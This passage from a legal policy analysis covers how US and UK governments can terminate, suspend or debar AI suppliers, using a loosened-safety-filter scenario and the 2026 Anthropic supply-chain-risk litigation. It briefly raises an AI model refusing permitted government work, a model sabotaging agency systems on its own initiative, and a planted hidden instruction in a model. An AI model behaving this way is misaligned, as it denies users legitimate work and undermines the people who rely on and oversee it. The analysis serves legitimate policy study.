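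An agency can therefore end a contract for convenience even if it is wrong about the facts. If its safety test wrongly indicates that a model gives dangerous answers, the agency can end the contract without compensating the supplier for lost profit, as long as it had reasonable grounds to rely on the test.

A supplier that alleges bad faith must overcome a presumption that officials act honestly. According to CRS, courts require clear and convincing evidence, and have generally looked for hostility towards the supplier or an intention to harm it. Suppliers occasionally win, as when GSA took work away from a builder, Sigal Construction, to get a better price from another contractor. An appeal board ruled this a breach and awarded Sigal its lost profit. An AI supplier that officials had publicly attacked would have more evidence of hostility than most, but the agency could reply that it simply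 wanted a model with different safeguards.

### Termination for cause

Termination for cause lets the agency stop paying for undelivered work and claim damages. The government has to prove the breach, and courts treat this kind of termination as a severe step.

Under a traditional fixed-price contract, the agency must usually send a cure notice before terminating for default, unless the problem is a missed delivery date. The notice describes the problem and gives the supplier at least 10 days to fix it. If the supplier fails, the agency can end the contract, buy a replacement and charge the supplier for the extra cost. For example, if eight months of a $1 million-a-month service remain and a replacement costs $1.2 million a month, the supplier owes $1.6 million. The contracting officer also records the termination in a federal database that other agencies check before they award contracts,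 so it can hurt the supplier's chances of winning other federal work.

If the agency turns out to have had no good cause to terminate, the termination normally becomes one for convenience, so the agency still doesn't owe the supplier its lost profit.

The codified rules for contracts on commercial terms also require a cure notice before termination for anything except late delivery, but they set no minimum number of days. The agency can terminate if the supplier fails to comply with any term of the contract, or fails to provide "adequate assurances of future performance" when asked. An agency that suspects a developer has stopped running its safety tests could ask for those assurances, and terminate if it got no adequate answer. This is useful because the agency may never be able to prove that the tests stopped.

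An integrator might have a defence that the developer lacks. Commercial terms excuse a supplier's failure if the cause was beyond its reasonable control and not its fault. The integrator could argue that it had no control over the developer's decision to loosen a filter. The agency would reply that the integrator chose the developer and negotiated the licence.

Agencies also need to check that the clause covers what they are buying. In a case brought by JKB Solutions, the Federal Circuit held that the commercial clause's paragraph on termination for convenience did not apply to JKB's service contract. The clause's title now includes commercial services, so an AI supplier would probably find it harder to argue that its services fall outside the clause. The FAR overhaul also covers the termination rules, and DoD's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul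 Part 49* (2026) told its contracting officers to use the revised version from February 2026.

Suppliers have no equivalent right to terminate the contract. EPA (2021) amended its purchasing rules partly because some suppliers' standard terms include such a right, in conflict with federal law.

### Termination under other transaction agreements

An other transaction agreement contains only the termination rights that the parties negotiated. Tillipman notes that Anthropic's 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was a two-year prototype deal. If an agreement like that had no convenience clause, the Pentagon could still stop placing orders unless it had promised a minimum amount. But it might owe damages for abandoning work it had already agreed to buy.

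The parties can also give the developer a right to terminate the contract, which standard federal contracts rarely do. For example, a developer might ask for the right to end the agreement if the military uses its model for domestic surveillance. Government negotiators could specify which safety failures justify termination for cause, how long the developer has to fix them and who decides whether the fix works.

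### Suspending a model

GSA's AI clause adds a quicker option for civilian agencies. Fox Rothschild's *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026) explained that under the March draft, the government could assess a system and then suspend it until the supplier had resolved any problems to the government's satisfaction. The June draft also tied suspension to performance problems. Will reports that the final clause lets the government suspend use of the model "at any time".

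The agency therefore doesn't have to prove a breach, or even finish its tests, before suspending use of a system. If a chatbot gives a member of the public instructions for making a poison, the agency can turn it off within hours and investigate afterwards. If the problem proves minor, the agency can turn the chatbot back on, whereas an agency that has ended the contract may need to run a new competition.

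An agency that suspends use of an AI model may still have to pay for the idle time. The FAR's standard stop-work clause, which appears in some traditional contracts, allows the government to pause work for up to 90 days and adjusts the price if the pause raises the supplier's costs. An agency that pays by use would owe nothing during a suspension, but one with a fixed monthly subscription might still owe the full fee. The suspension would then protect the agency's staff and the public but put little pressure on the supplier. The agency could avoid this by specifying in the order that the fee stops if a failed safety test causes the suspension.

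Officials can also use the right to suspend a contract at any time for purposes unrelated to safety. Corynne McSherry, a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, told Will that the phrase "unsolicited ideological content" could let the government refuse to work with a supplier whose model's content it disliked. The right to suspend makes that easier because the agency doesn't first have to show that the content broke a rule.

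### The cap on decommissioning costs

If the government ends a contract for cause, the supplier may have to pay some of the cost of removing the model, which could include disconnecting it from the agency's systems and retrieving the agency's data. The March draft made suppliers liable for "reasonable decommissioning costs" after a termination over the unbiased AI principles, without setting a limit. The June draft required the contracting officer to set a cap in advance as a percentage of the contract's value, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. The final clause sets the cap at 25% of the affected task or delivery order.

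A cap makes the risk easier for a supplier to price or insure, which matters most to small companies. But like withheld payments, the capped liability shrinks with the contract price. On a $50,000 OneGov order, the supplier would owe at most $12,500, even if the agency had connected the model to dozens of systems.

The cap applies only to decommissioning costs. An agency could presumably still claim the extra price of a replacement under the ordinary rules on termination for cause.

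### A weakened safeguard, day by day

Suppose an agency places a one-year, $40 million order for a frontier model directly with the developer under GSA's clause. The order requires the model to refuse at least 99% of a set of dangerous requests. Halfway through the year, the developer deliberately loosens a filter, and the refusal rate falls to 80%.

| Day | Step | Does the agency need the supplier's cooperation? |
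|---|---|---|
| 0 | The supplier loosens the filter | The agency has no part in this step |
| 7 | The supplier's notice is due | Yes, unless the agency's own tests reveal the change first |
| 8 | The agency suspends use of the model | No, if it controls its users' access |
| 10 | The contracting officer sends a cure notice allowing 14 days | No |
| 24 | The deadline to restore the filter passes | Yes, because only the supplier can restore it |
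| 25 | The contracting officer terminates the order for cause | No |
| Afterwards | The agency removes the model and the supplier deletes the agency's data | Partly |
| Afterwards | The agency recovers up to $10 million in decommissioning costs | Yes, unless it can deduct them from money it owes or wins the dispute |

The $10 million cap is 25% of the $40 million order. The agency can recover its actual decommissioning costs up to that amount, so if decommissioning costs $13 million, the agency absorbs $3 million. In both GSA drafts, a supplier owed these costs only after a termination over the unbiased AI principles. Will describes the final cap as applying after a termination for cause, so the example assumes that it also covers a termination over a weakened safeguard.

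The agency can terminate for cause only because the order sets a 99% standard. GSA's clause requires notice when guardrails weaken, but the supplier in the example could meet that duty by sending notice on day 7. Without the 99% standard, the agency could still suspend the model or end the order for convenience, but it would have no clear breach and probably no claim to the $10 million.

A direct supplier that loosened a filter could probably restore it within the 14 days, but one that had retrained the model might need much longer. *Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology* (2026), from ACT, a trade group for small technology companies, objected that the June draft set no minimum time between the government's notice and a termination over the unbiased AI principles, and asked for a reasonable fixed period. For a safety problem, a longer period is less risky if the agency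 has already suspended the model.

An integrator might not be able to fix the model. The Coalition for Government Procurement (CGP, 2026) pointed out that most contractors in this market integrate or use models they don't control. An integrator could ask the developer to restore the filter, add its own filter or switch to another model. If none of these worked in time, the integrator would lose the order because of the developer's decision, while the developer might lose only one of its many customers.

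Terminating for cause could also force the agency to disclose its test questions, and it would need new ones once the supplier had seen them. Under the June draft, the government could keep its test methods secret unless it relied on them to end a contract over the unbiased AI principles. A supplier fighting a termination over how its model handled dangerous requests would probably ask a court to order the same disclosure.

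If the court found the test unfair, the agency would lose its claim to as much as $10 million and might owe the supplier another $2 million in termination charges. An agency with weak evidence could therefore reasonably choose termination for convenience from the start, even if it was fairly sure the supplier had broken the contract.

### The A-12 aircraft

The longest dispute over a US termination for default (what traditional contracts call termination for cause) concerned the A-12, a stealth attack aircraft for the Navy. McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics won the development contract in 1988, with a ceiling of about $4.8 billion. By 1990 the aircraft was overweight, late and far over budget. The Navy ended the contract in January 1991 and demanded back about $1.35 billion it had paid the companies.

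The companies sued, arguing that the government had made the work harder by withholding knowledge of stealth technology it had gained from earlier secret aircraft. The trial court first ruled that the Navy had not properly decided that the companies were in default. It treated the termination as one for convenience and in 1998 awarded the companies about $1.2 billion. An appeals court reversed that decision the next year, and further rulings and appeals followed.

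The case reached the Supreme Court in 2011. The companies couldn't fully argue their defence about stealth technology because the evidence was a state secret. The court ruled that if secrecy prevents judges from deciding a plausible defence, they should leave both sides where they stood before the lawsuit. In that situation, the Navy could not get its $1.35 billion back, and the companies could not collect their $1.2 billion. The parties settled in January 2014, 23 years after the termination. Boeing, which had bought McDonnell Douglas, supplied three aircraft, and General Dynamics gave the Navy a credit towards a destroyer. Together these were worth about $400 million, or roughly 30% of what the Navy had demanded, before interest.

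Secrecy could cause the same problem with AI. If an agency terminated a contract because a model had failed a classified test of whether it helps with cyberattacks, the supplier might plausibly argue that the test was faulty but have no way to examine it in court. The judges might then refuse to award money to either side, so the agency would be free of the model but couldn't count on recovering its costs.

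### The e-Borders contract

In 2007 Britain's Home Office hired Raytheon to build e-Borders, a system for collecting and checking data on people entering and leaving the country. The contract was worth about £750 million. The Home Office ended it in July 2010, blaming Raytheon for missed milestones.

In August 2014 an arbitration tribunal found that the Home Office had terminated the contract unlawfully. It awarded Raytheon about £224 million, including £50 million in damages, £126 million for assets the Home Office had acquired under the contract and £38 million in interest. A High Court judge then found that the tribunal had failed to deal with some of the Home Office's arguments, and in early 2015 set the award aside and ordered a new arbitration. The two sides settled that March, and the Home Office paid Raytheon £150 million. The Home Office had also spent about £35 million on legal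 costs, according to Britain's National Audit Office.

The Home Office took a bigger legal risk than a US agency would have. Under English law, a customer that wrongly ends a contract for breach is normally in breach itself and can owe the supplier's lost profit, unless the contract provides otherwise. A British department buying AI should therefore negotiate a clause that treats a mistaken termination for breach as a no-fault termination, as US contracts do.

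Both governments were trying to enforce fairly concrete promises to build a system on schedule, but they still had to argue about who had caused the delays and whether they had followed the right steps before terminating. With a duty to use "reasonable efforts" on safety, the parties would also argue about what the promise meant. An agency that wants to be able to terminate therefore needs a measurable standard, such as the 99% refusal rate, and a deadline for fixing failures. These two disputes are famous because they went so badly, so they are a poor guide to how long an ordinary termination takes. But a frontier AI contract could easily be large enough for the supplier to fight as hard as Raytheon did.

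### The JEDI cloud contract

The Pentagon ended its JEDI contract far more cheaply because it did not accuse the supplier of a breach. JEDI was a plan to buy up to $10 billion of cloud computing from one company over 10 years. Microsoft won the contract in October 2019. Amazon challenged the award, arguing that President Trump's hostility towards Amazon had influenced the decision. In February 2020, a court stopped the work while the case continued.

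In July 2021 the Pentagon cancelled JEDI, saying its needs had changed, and began terminating Microsoft's contract for convenience. The contract guaranteed Microsoft only $1 million of orders. In December 2022 the Pentagon gave Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle places on a replacement contract worth up to $9 billion in total.

An AI agreement with a $200 million ceiling may similarly guarantee the supplier very little, so the government can end the agreement at low cost if it has placed few orders. But the supplier also has less reason to fear termination if it hasn't counted on the money. A company can also keep the government as a customer after its contract is terminated for convenience, as Microsoft did through its place on the replacement contract.

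### When the threat works

A threat to terminate can change a supplier's behaviour while the supplier still stands to earn money from the contract. In the example, about $20 million of the order remains when the supplier loosens the filter. If its profit margin is 30%, termination would cost it $6 million in profit, plus up to $10 million for decommissioning. If restoring the filter for the agency alone would cost $200,000, the supplier has a strong financial reason to restore it.

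The calculation changes if the agency demands the stricter filter for all of the supplier's customers. Suppose the supplier loosened the filter because customers were leaving for less restrictive models, and restoring it for everyone would cost $50 million a year in profit. The supplier would do better to lose the government order. Its best option would be to offer the agency a separate, stricter version, which would satisfy the order without changing the version other customers use.

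The threat of termination also has to be believable, which depends on how easily the agency can switch to another model. Even when the Pentagon ordered the removal of Claude in 2026, it allowed 180 days to complete it. A supplier that expects the agency to need months to switch may take a 14-day cure notice less seriously. Suspending the model for a week would be a less disruptive way for the agency to show that it can manage without it.

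Once the agency terminates the contract, it loses most of its influence over the model. It can no longer demand notices about weakened guardrails, and it may lose its right to run tests. Zava notes that the supplier must delete the agency's data at the end of the contract and document the deletion, but this does not change the underlying model. The supplier can keep selling the weakened version to hospitals, schools and members of the public, who may never learn why the agency ended its contract.

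Tillipman warns that termination can't replace governance. She is writing about developers that object to how the military uses their models, and points out that by the time a developer withdraws its technology, the use it objected to has already happened. Termination by an agency has the same limitation. It can stop a model from giving dangerous answers to the agency's users from day 25, or from day 8 if the agency suspends it first, but it can't undo the answers the model had already given.

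## Excluding a supplier from government work

Exclusion stops a supplier from bidding for later government contracts, and can also stop other contractors from using its product in their government work. US agencies can suspend or debar a company they consider dishonest or unreliable, and two supply chain laws let them exclude technology they consider a risk to national security. In March 2026 the Pentagon used both laws against Anthropic, which had refused to permit all lawful military uses of Claude. A court in California struck down one exclusion, and an appeals court in Washington upheld the other.

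### Suspension and debarment

Federal agencies may award contracts only to responsible suppliers, meaning companies with the ability, record and integrity to do the work. An agency can debar a company that does not meet this standard, usually for up to three years. Under the codified FAR, the agency needs either a conviction or civil judgment for an offence such as fraud, or evidence that the company probably committed serious misconduct. That misconduct can include deliberately failing to do what a contract requires.

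Suspension is a temporary exclusion during an investigation or court case. It requires less evidence than debarment and takes effect immediately. It normally ends after 12 months if nobody has started legal proceedings, though the Justice Department can ask for another six months.

One agency's decision to exclude a company applies across the executive branch. The company can usually finish its existing contracts, but agencies can't extend them or award new ones unless an agency head finds a compelling reason. Other contractors also need a compelling reason to give the company a subcontract above a fairly low value. The subcontract rule exempts off-the-shelf products, so an integrator might still be able to use a debarred developer's standard model.

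Agencies may debar a company only to protect the government, not to punish the company. A company that has dismissed the managers responsible for the misconduct and fixed its controls can therefore argue that it is now trustworthy. Many cases end in an administrative agreement, in which the company promises reforms and stays eligible for contracts. For example, an AI developer that had signed false statements about its safety tests might avoid debarment by agreeing to let an outside monitor read its test logs and interview its staff for three years. The government would learn more about the developer's safety work than it could under GSA's AI clause, and the developer would risk losing all its federal sales if it broke the agreement.

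### Britain's debarment list

The UK's Procurement Act 2023, in force since February 2025, lets ministers investigate a supplier and put it on a central debarment list. Public bodies must generally reject bids from a supplier listed on mandatory grounds, such as a conviction for certain serious crimes. Each body can decide whether to reject a supplier listed on discretionary grounds, which include professional misconduct and a breach of a public contract serious enough to lead to termination, damages or a settlement. Ministers can also list a supplier that threatens national security.

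Listing requires that the problem is continuing or likely to happen again, so a supplier can avoid the list by reforming. Buyers must check whether a bidder's planned subcontractors are on the list, so a listing could also affect a developer that sells its model to the government only through integrators.

In February 2025 the government said it would use the new powers to investigate companies criticised by the public inquiry into the Grenfell Tower fire, which killed 72 people. The inquiry found that manufacturers misled customers about the fire safety of their cladding and insulation. An AI developer that misled customers about its safety tests could face a similar investigation, although ministers would have to show that its conduct fell under one of the Act's grounds for exclusion.

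### Boeing's rocket launches

In July 2003 the US Air Force suspended three Boeing units that built and launched rockets. Boeing had held thousands of pages of Lockheed Martin's documents while the two were competing for launch contracts in the late 1990s. The Air Force moved seven launches, worth about $1 billion, from Boeing to Lockheed, and barred Boeing from competing for three more.

The suspension lasted 20 months, but the Air Force waived it more than once because it needed Boeing's rockets. Only Boeing and Lockheed could launch the military's largest satellites, and the Air Force wanted to keep both in the business in case one company's rocket was grounded. It lifted the suspension in March 2005, after Boeing tightened its ethics programme and accepted further oversight.

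The Air Force got some reforms, but it had suspended only three units of a company with revenue of about $50 billion a year. An agency would struggle to suspend only part of a frontier AI developer, because most of the developer's products run on the same few models. The agency would have to exclude either nearly everything the developer sells or nothing.

### Two supply chain laws

The older supply chain law, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, covers the Pentagon's national security systems, such as those used for intelligence or commanding troops. Congress passed it in 2010 out of fear that the global IT industry had left military systems open to attack. The newer law, section 4713 of title 41, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and covers information technology that any federal agency buys.

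Under both laws, an official must find in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists further steps under section 3252. The Defense Secretary must consult procurement officials and notify Congress, and Pentagon rules require a risk assessment from the department's under secretary for intelligence.

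| | Debarment | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the official decides | Whether the company is a responsible supplier | Whether an adversary could subvert a national security system | Whether any person could manipulate an IT product |
| Who decides | A designated official at any agency | The Defense Secretary | The head of the agency concerned |
| Notice to the company | Before debarment, but a suspension can come first | The law does not require notice beforehand | Beforehand, unless the matter is urgent |
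| Effect on other contractors | Limits most subcontracts with the company | Keeps the product out of their work on covered systems | Bars them from using the supplier in work for that agency |

Neither law lets an official forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with the supplier. A company that makes boots for the army could still use an excluded AI model to write its advertisements.

The two laws define a supply chain risk differently. Section 3252 covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it. Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" may do similar things or "otherwise manipulate" a product to "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" how it works, as the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) explains. This difference helped the Pentagon win its case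 in Washington after losing in California.

The government more typically applies the "supply-chain risk" label to companies it suspects of ties to hostile governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*).

### Anthropic's two restrictions

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for military customers was looser than its public one and allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could identify a target and fire on it without a human decision.

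That autumn the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its own staff. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to officials that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law hadn't anticipated. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

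On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand a general rule by directing officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Defense Department contract for AI services. On 24 February he met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

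### The March designations

On the afternoon of 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for heavy users such as the Pentagon. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply chain risk and that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Agencies started blocking Claude that day. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon.

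Hegseth signed the formal determinations on 3 March, one under each law, and Anthropic received letters about them the next day. Anthropic (2026) told the D.C. Circuit that it did not receive the full section 4713 determination until 19 March. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, set out the Pentagon's reasoning in a four-page memo that made four complaints.

- Anthropic insisted on limits stricter than the law.
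- It wanted an "approval role" in military decisions. Michael later said this referred to Anthropic's suggestion that officials could call it for an exception to a restriction.
- It had become "increasingly hostile" in the press during the negotiations.
- One of its executives had questioned how a Pentagon contractor used Claude in a military operation. Amodei had already told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

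On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." On 5 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all the department's systems within 180 days and to write the ban into its contracts.

As Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review* pointed out, the Pentagon could have wound down its relationship with Anthropic through ordinary procurement channels, but instead used a law that agencies rarely invoke. Ending the agreement through those channels would have been much simpler. It would have cost Anthropic some or all of the $200 million, whereas the designations also threatened its sales to the Pentagon's other contractors.

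### The California judgment

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because only the D.C. Circuit can hear a challenge to an exclusion under section 4713. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the other measures on 26 March and on 27 August ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims.

Lin held that Anthropic did not fit section 3252's definition of a supply chain risk. Michael had warned in a memo that the company could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. But the government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that the company could not access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. The military's version of Claude could change only if someone replaced it with a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers would test first. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

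The Pentagon had also failed to follow the required steps. Its records did not describe any less intrusive measure it had considered. Hegseth's order to military contractors had no basis in section 3252, which does not let him control their unrelated business.

Lin also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in breach of the First Amendment. The Pentagon had accepted the two restrictions for about two years and praised the product. It began to mention a supply chain risk only after the dispute became public, and Hegseth attacked the company's "arrogance" and "rhetoric" in his announcement. In his memo, Michael cited Anthropic's statements to the press as a reason not to trust it.

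The court struck down the section 3252 designation, the president's ban and the order to military contractors. The Pentagon remained free to choose another AI supplier. The court could not remove the designation under section 4713, so the Pentagon and its contractors still could not use Claude for Pentagon work. Civilian agencies could keep buying Claude.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to pause the section 4713 designation while it considered the case. In an order quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war. At the May hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was unpredictable, and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental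 black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Rao joined. They gave "manipulate" a broad dictionary meaning, "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", and read "deny" as declining to grant or allow. On that reading, a supplier can be a supply chain risk without bad intentions. The question is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in the case.

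The majority's best argument is that, for a commander, software that refuses an order during a battle has the same result whether a foreign spy sabotaged it or a well-meaning company trained it to refuse. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail. Congress also used "any person" in Section 4713, whereas it had used "adversary" in the older law.

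The judges found that the Pentagon had evidence for its concern. Anthropic admitted that it trained restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users. In 2025, for example, the ordinary commercial version refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic helped fix the problem. The dispute over the overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed.

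Lin had treated the two restrictions on the military as purely contractual, because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them on the Pentagon's systems. The D.C. Circuit put more weight on Anthropic's general ability to decide what Claude will refuse. A developer can have this ability even without remote access to a deployed model, because it trains the model before delivery.

The majority agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy, but found that the advocacy hadn't caused the exclusion. The Pentagon had signed the 2025 agreement even though Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and it kept negotiating after Amodei published an essay in January 2026 calling for limits on AI weapons. It acted only when Anthropic finally rejected the contract term. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026)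 reproduces this part of the opinion.

This timeline is good evidence that the refusal mattered, but it doesn't separate the effect of the refusal from that of the publicity, because Anthropic announced its final refusal in a public statement and Hegseth responded the next day. Lin and the majority looked at largely the same events and drew opposite conclusions about Hegseth's motive.

### The dissent and the petition for rehearing

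Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought section 4713 did not authorise the exclusion. She did not need to decide whether the exclusion also violated the First Amendment.

Courts often interpret a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the specific items before it. In section 4713, "otherwise manipulate" comes after sabotage, maliciously introducing unwanted functions and extracting data. Henderson argued from the law's wording and legislative history that Congress was targeting "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". Anthropic, by contrast, had openly told the Pentagon what it would not allow.

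Her strongest point is that the majority's reading would let agencies use a law about saboteurs to win contract negotiations. Many technology companies limit how customers can use their products. If enforcing such a limit counts as manipulation, then a supplier that is willing and able to enforce one is certain to "manipulate" its product, and an agency that thinks the limit unreasonable can call the supplier a national security risk.

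On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the decision would leave US companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) argues that Congress's statements about the law support a narrower reading than the one the majority based on a dictionary.

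The court had not ruled on the petition for rehearing by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expected the court to grant it, because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until the court grants a rehearing, the September ruling is the leading interpretation of section 4713.

### How much exclusion can cost

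Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". If that means at least $2 billion, the loss would be at least 10 times the ceiling of its Pentagon agreement. Anthropic had reason to choose a high figure because it made the estimate for a lawsuit. The estimate also included the effect of the broad ban on military contractors that Lin later struck down, so the remaining designation should cost the company less.

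Much of the threatened revenue came from companies, not agencies. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the measures. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract replaced Claude in its non-defence work for the Food and Drug Administration. Even after the narrower D.C. Circuit ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* that government contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. It can be easier for an integrator to drop a model than to prove that no employee uses it on Pentagon work.

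Exclusion therefore threatens a supplier with a larger financial loss than any other measure an agency can take under procurement law. In the earlier example, a supplier that skipped $400,000 of safety tests might still save money if the only penalty were a small deduction from its invoice. Even a 1% chance of exclusion would outweigh those savings if the supplier stood to lose billions in sales.

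Anthropic still refused to give up its two restrictions, telling the court that dropping them would "erode the very purpose" for which it was founded. A developer asked to run one more test, or to guard its model weights better, would probably have far less reason to refuse. But a major AI supplier knows that an agency head is unlikely to exclude it over one missed test.

### Safeguards as a supply chain risk

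The Pentagon used the threat of exclusion to try to remove two safeguards, and the D.C. Circuit's reasoning could apply to other developers. All the leading developers train their models to refuse some requests and decide how the next version will behave. If the government is right that Claude is no riskier than any other black-box model, other developers' models raise the same concern.

For example, the army biodefence laboratory described earlier might ask its question about how a virus spreads, and the model might refuse because the developer trained it to. Under the majority's reading, the developer has arguably manipulated the model's design to deny one of its functions, and its good motive would not be a defence. The laboratory might really need the answer, but the usual solution is to negotiate access for approved researchers, much as Anthropic did for the Centers for Disease Control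 and Prevention.

The ruling allows, but does not require, an agency head to treat safeguards as risks, given a written finding and supporting evidence. The evidence against Anthropic included its refusal of a term the Pentagon considered essential. A developer that has safeguards but accepts "any lawful use" would be at less risk of exclusion.

The military can reasonably worry about a supplier's control, because an army that can't predict when its software will refuse an order has a serious problem. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, criticised Lin for giving too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a vendor controls lawful military uses of a critical technology. Thayer, a lawyer at the America First Policy Institute, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit.

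But a contract can reduce this kind of uncertainty. The parties could list the requests the model will refuse, test the model before each deployment and forbid changes to it during an operation. The Pentagon already tested each new version of Claude. If it still found the restrictions unacceptable, it could buy a different model without threatening Anthropic's business with its contractors.

Writing a safeguard into the contract may not protect the developer either. The Pentagon had used Claude under the two restrictions before it called Anthropic a risk for insisting on them. A developer that negotiates a safeguard therefore has to consider whether a later official will demand its removal.

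Developers may also become less willing to speak publicly about safety. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggested that contractors might be more careful about publicising disputes with the Pentagon. If a developer discovers that its model is unreliable at identifying military targets, its lawyers may now advise it to tell only the customer, even though the public would benefit from knowing.

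### Could an agency exclude an unsafe developer?

If a government wanted to improve safety by excluding suppliers, the supply chain laws would help with some problems and be almost useless for others. The table gives a rough assessment.

| What the developer does | Case under the supply chain laws | Case for debarment |
|---|---|---|
| Secures its systems so badly that a foreign state could tamper with the model | Strong | Possible, if it broke a contract |
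| Loosens a safety filter without telling the agency | Arguable under section 4713 | Possible, if the contract required notice |
| Skips a required safety test and lies about it | Weak | Strong |
| Skips a safety test that no contract required | Weak | Weak |

The strongest case for excluding a supplier involves poor security. Both laws concern what someone might do to a product, whether or not that person is the supplier. If hackers working for a foreign government could enter a developer's training systems and plant a hidden instruction in its model, the model would be unsafe to use even if the developer were loyal. The agency would still have to explain why a less intrusive measure, such as requiring better security within 60 days, wouldn't be enough. Theft of the model's weights is harder to fit into the laws, since copying them doesn't affect the agency's version.

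A developer that quietly loosened a filter might fall under the D.C. Circuit's broad reading of section 4713, because it would have changed the model's design in a way that affects how the model works. An agency could argue that the developer's control over the model was a risk because the developer used that control carelessly. If the full court adopts Henderson's view, this argument would probably fail unless the developer had acted deceptively.

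The laws are a poor fit for a developer that simply fails to look for dangers. If a model helps a member of the public design a pathogen because nobody tested for that ability, no one has manipulated anything. The agency's own systems may also be unaffected, so it is hard to describe the problem as a risk to the government's supply chain. Section 4713 would also be hard to apply if a model sabotaged an agency's computers on its own initiative, because the section refers to acts by a "person". The agency might have to argue that the developer was responsible because of how it trained the model.

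Debarment suits broken safety promises better than a designation like the one the Pentagon gave Anthropic, because the debarring official considers the company's honesty and record. A developer that signed ten false statements about its tests has given the government reason to doubt everything else it certifies. Debarment also gives the company clearer chances to respond, and it can end in an agreement to fix the problem. The Pentagon did not list any reforms that would lift Anthropic's designation.

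However, unless a contract requires tests for dangerous capabilities, a developer could run almost none and still be a responsible supplier in the legal sense, so the agency couldn't debar it for failing to test. The agency would also need to be willing to do without the model for months or years, since debarment is less of a deterrent to a developer that expects waivers like those Boeing received.

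## Escrow, data rights and compelled supply

An agency could drop a supplier more easily if it could keep running the supplier's model. Escrow might make that possible. The supplier deposits its technology with a third party, who releases it to the customer if specified events occur. Defence buyers also rely on data rights, the government's licence to use, copy and share technical data and software from a contract. The Defense Production Act lets the US government, in some cases, order a company to supply it. These tools can help a government keep using a model, but they do much less to make the model safer.

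### How software escrow works

Customers use escrow mainly to protect themselves in case a supplier goes out of business. Suppose a city depends on a small company's program for handling emergency calls. The city can run the program but can't repair it, because only the company has the source code, the version that programmers read and edit. An escrow agreement between the city, the company and an escrow agent would work in four steps.

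1. The company deposits the source code with the agent, along with instructions for building and running the program. It makes a new deposit when the program changes.
2. The agent verifies the deposit. A basic check confirms that the files are present and readable, while a thorough one rebuilds the program from them. The escrow company Escode says in Escode's *FAQs Verification Services* that this takes between half a day and five days. It recommends a check after every significant update, or at least once a year for critical software.
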